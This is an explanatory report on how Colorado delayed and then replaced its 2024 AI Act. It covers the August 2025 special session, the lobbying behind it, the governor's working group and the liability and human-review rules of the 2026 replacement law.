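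Polis signed SB 4 on August 28, and it took effect on November 25, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025). It did not take effect immediately because Rodriguez's final amendment had removed the safety clause, which declares that a law is needed immediately for public peace, health or safety. A Colorado law with this clause can take effect as soon as the governor signs it, and voters cannot petition for a referendum on it. Without the clause, SB 4 had to wait until ninety days after the session. If opponents had gathered enough signatures by then, the delay could not have taken effect before the November 2026 election, and the 2024 act would have begun on February 1, 2026, as originally scheduled.

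## Did the tech industry win, and how large was its lobby?

Technology companies won a delay in August 2025 and a much lighter law in May 2026. Their lobby was large, but smaller than the 150 lobbyists reported in one newspaper column. They also had many allies outside the industry.

### Where the number 150 came from

"More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists" to shape SB 4, according to Axios' *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025), which was based on state lobbying records and published on the last day of the session. Simon (2025) quotes this finding in *Colorado's AI Act*, an article for Business Law Today. Amazon, major health care companies and a coalition of technology executives had each hired more than one lobbyist.

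Vince Bzdek, executive editor of The Gazette, cited Axios but changed its claim. He wrote in *The big winner of the special session?* (2025) that the tech industry had hired all 150 lobbyists, 50 more than the state's 100 legislators. Simon quoted Axios correctly but then made the same mistake, writing that "the industry" had mobilized more than 150 lobbyists.

FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) includes an early and incomplete list of lobbyists registered on SB 4. The list, which contradicts the changed version, has 47 entries for about 24 clients. Of these entries, 32 are for clients seeking amendments, ten for clients monitoring the bill and five for supporters. Nobody on the list had registered as an opponent.

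The supporters were the ACLU of Colorado, the state AFL-CIO, and a Latina reproductive rights organization and its action fund. Other clients included United Airlines, the health insurers' trade association, mortgage lenders and the Colorado Municipal League, which represents cities and towns. Technology clients, counting phone and cable companies, account for 23 of the 47 entries. If the full list had a similar mix, the industry hired perhaps half of the 150.

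The list also counts some work twice, because lobbying firms and their staff register separately. Scott Chase and the firm Politicalworks are each listed for Comcast, Microsoft, eBay and a payments coalition, making eight entries for what was probably one lobbyist's work. The 47 entries name only 22 people and eight firms.

The lobbying was still heavy for a six-day session. In the 2026 regular session, more than 200 companies and organizations hired lobbyists to follow a worker safety bill, and nine other bills drew the attention of more than 100 organizations and lobbyists, according to Axios (2026). SB 4 would have been among the most closely watched bills of an ordinary year, but others would have drawn similar attention.

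Registrations do not measure spending. Rodriguez told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the money spent on AI policy could have built "a wing here at the Capitol" (News From The States, 2026), but he was expressing frustration, not giving an estimate. Bzdek reported that lobbying on all subjects in Colorado cost a record $69.6 million in the 2023–24 fiscal year, more than double the amount a decade earlier.

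### Who spoke for and against SB 4

Supporters outnumbered everyone else at the bill's only hearing with public testimony in the Senate, on August 21. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025) lists 45 witnesses:

| Position | Witnesses | Who they included |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 26 | AARP, the ACLU, the AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, eight people speaking for themselves |
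| Amend | 14 | TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, school executives, two state offices |
| Oppose | 3 | NetChoice, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, the Colorado Independent AI Coalition |
| Neutral | 2 | The Colorado Bankers Association, the Common Sense Institute |

This was a big change from May, when hardly anyone had spoken in favor of Rodriguez's earlier rewrite. Consumer groups, unions and disability advocates now had a bill they wanted. The committee's Republicans still opposed SB 4, which passed 4 to 3 on party lines.

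"Amend" could mean anything from making a technical correction to removing the bill's main provisions. The Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, told Rodriguez that it might be technically impossible to identify the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced a decision. JJ Ament, president of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, opposed AI laws altogether, advising "don't pass these bills", according to Colorado Politics' *AI regulation, taxes* (2025).

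Two state offices, the Governor's Office of Information Technology and the economic development office, asked for amendments alongside the technology companies. Both belong to Polis's administration.

### The industry's allies

Many public officials also wanted to change the 2024 act. On the first day of the session, the mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora, who had different political affiliations, urged legislators not to let it take effect as written. In their letter, which appears in Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025), they warned that the act would burden schools and hospitals, cost more than $5 million to carry out and drive investment out of the state.

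The mayors hoped technology companies and consumer advocates would reach an agreement, and they wanted a delay if the talks needed more time. They did not ask for repeal. Polis took a similar position that day, saying he would accept a new framework, a delay or some combination. Attorney General Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, had already asked in May for a delay.

Polis was a particularly valuable ally for the industry. He was a former technology entrepreneur, and Bzdek noted that Polis had vetoed a bill to regulate AI software that sets rents. He had also supported a failed proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, according to Tech Policy Press. But the mayors, schools and hospitals were worried about their own costs, and their objections would have mattered even if the technology companies had hired no lobbyists.

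### Who won in August?

Bzdek called the tech industry the session's "biggest winner". He pointed to its lobbyists, a sympathetic governor and the industry's importance to the state's economy, where it provides a tenth of jobs. He also suggested that businesses may lobby so hard in Colorado because Democrats hold all the major state offices, leaving business groups few other ways to win.

Several Democrats agreed that the industry had prevailed, and some complained that its lobbyists were bullying the legislature. Senator Julie Gonzales of Denver voted for the delay but told colleagues they had "witnessed the stunning brunt of AI leverage". Business groups were pleased, and in a statement published by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025), its president, Loren Furman, thanked Rodriguez for giving companies more time instead of "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process".

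Simon disagreed, arguing that the industry had failed because the 2024 act was "still standing", with its impact assessments, appeals and other duties intact. Companies had won no exemptions or protection from liability. The sponsors had already offered a three-month delay, he added, so the lobbying had gained the companies only a little extra time.

Simon was right about the text of the law, but his comparison of the delays is misleading. The three-month delay applied to SB 4's disclosure duties, which would have replaced the 2024 act's heavier requirements. The five-month delay that the companies got left those heavier requirements in place. He also gave the companies too little credit for stopping joint and several liability, which was their main objection in the final days.

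His predictions were less accurate. He wrote that politics had "shifted decidedly against" the industry and that wholesale changes had become "practically impossible" with only months left before the new deadline, but lawmakers made such changes within nine months.

Bzdek was closer to the truth about August, although he credited only the industry and the governor, when local governments and moderate Democrats had also wanted a delay. The companies had blocked a rule they feared and gained time, but they had not yet changed the law.

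### The working group's plan

In October 2025, Polis assembled a working group of industry representatives and experts on civil rights and privacy. The group met in private and announced a unanimous plan on March 17, 2026, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026).

The plan settled the dispute over liability largely in the developers' favor. Developers and deployers would each be liable for their own share of the fault, and a developer could avoid liability if a customer used its system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or agreed to. In return, people would get an explanation when AI contributed to a decision against them, and could ask for a person to review the decision.

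Rodriguez was cautiously positive. He wanted some adjustments but told Axios that the group had "kept the framework" and was trying to keep the important parts of the policy (*Colorado nears deal to amend AI law*, 2026).

The August delay made this process much easier. Without it, the 2024 act would have taken effect on February 1, about six weeks before the group published its plan, and companies would have been complying with a law the state was preparing to discard.

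### What the 2026 replacement changed

Lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, 2026, and both chambers had passed it by May 9. Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) that the legislature had adopted the working group's proposal "nearly verbatim". In one change that favored consumers, lawmakers gave companies 60 days to correct a violation before facing penalties, rather than the 90 the group had proposed.

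The biggest change was the shift from preventing discrimination to informing people about decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, described the loss of the duty of care, the risk assessments and the notices to the attorney general as the main structural difference between the two laws. The replacement does not mention algorithmic discrimination and leaves the subject to existing anti-discrimination law.

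But Rodriguez and Titone had already offered to give up most of these duties in SB 4. Comparing the replacement with their bill, as well as with the 2024 act, gives a better idea of what changed after August:

| | 2024 act | SB 4 as introduced | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Deployers' impact assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Explanation to the person affected | After an unfavorable decision | After any decision, with up to twenty characteristics | After an unfavorable decision, with more detail on request |
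| Appeal or human review | Yes | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| Damages in discrimination cases | No special rule | Developer and deployer each liable for the full amount | Each liable for its share of fault |

Consumer advocates therefore recovered the human review that SB 4 would have taken away. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the rejected nurse could ask the hospital to have a trained person reconsider her application. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and may not simply defer to it. The hospital can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable, which gives employers considerable discretion.

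She would also have the right to correct false information, such as the gap in employment that never happened. The hospital would have thirty days after rejecting her to describe how the software contributed to the decision. She could then ask for the product's name and the kinds of personal data it had used, but she would not get SB 4's list of the characteristics that most influenced the decision. The law exempts hospitals from most of its requirements when they treat patients, but not when they hire.

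The liability rules changed the most from SB 4. They use proportionate fault, so the nurse would again bear the loss if the hospital was bankrupt, unless another Colorado law already let her collect the hospital's share from the vendor. The vendor would owe nothing under these rules if the hospital had used the software in a way the vendor had not intended, advertised or agreed to.

Developers did not get everything they wanted. The replacement law expressly allows courts to hold them liable under state anti-discrimination law, which the industry could have tried to contest. It also generally voids contract terms that would make a customer pay for the vendor's discrimination. This matters most to schools and small businesses, which seldom have the bargaining power to refuse such terms.

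The replacement covers somewhat fewer decisions. It leaves out legal services, one of the eight areas in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), and treats insurers subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms as already complying. Its general test for coverage is whether a system's output was more than a trivial factor in a decision and affected the outcome. The old test was not very different. The EFF, a digital rights group, described it as covering systems that assisted in a decision and could alter its outcome.

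A table in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's comparison of the two laws wrongly lists joint and several liability as a feature of the 2024 act. According to a summary by the New Mexico Legislature, only the attorney general could enforce the act, by seeking fines and court orders, and there was no private right to sue. The firm probably confused the act with SB 4, which would have introduced joint and several liability.

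### Who supported the replacement

Every sponsor of the four AI bills from August except Weinberg also sponsored the replacement. They included Rodriguez and Titone, as well as all four sponsors of HB 25B-1008 and Baisley, who had wanted to repeal the 2024 act.

Axios (2026) reported that the ACLU and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce both supported the bill at its first hearing on May 5. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU called it "an important step" toward helping people understand how automated systems affect them. Some technology groups wanted lighter enforcement against developers, while some consumer advocates wanted stronger protections. Critics objected that the working group had written the policy in private.

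Rodriguez, who sponsored the bill, told the committee that he was "not happy" with the result but considered it a start. After the bill passed, he said that "everybody lost and everybody won", as quoted in Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). Business groups were more satisfied, and Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) counted the rewrite among their major wins.

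The ACLU's support makes it hard to call the replacement a simple surrender to the industry. Still, the industry won the argument that had ended the August deal. Under the new law, developers will not have to cover a customer's share of the damages or help produce lists of twenty characteristics.

Lobbying was only one source of pressure. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in a lawsuit that the U.S. Department of Justice also pursued, and sponsors said repealing the act would make the case moot, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). President Trump had also issued an executive order against state AI regulation. Consumer advocates who rejected the compromise risked having a law the state could not enforce.

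### What happened to June 30?

The replacement law superseded the June 30, 2026 start date that lawmakers had chosen in August. Its requirements apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon told companies that many of the procedures they had prepared for the June date were no longer required.

The replacement's wording is less clear than that advice suggests, because the section repealing the 2024 act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. A literal reading would leave the old act in place for the second half of 2026. Lawyers generally treated the June date as canceled, and a federal court had in any case blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

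Some readers may have gotten the opposite impression from Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), published on June 8. According to its headline, a right to appeal AI decisions would begin in 22 days. The article itself correctly described the deadline as "effectively dead" and said the replacement would start in January.
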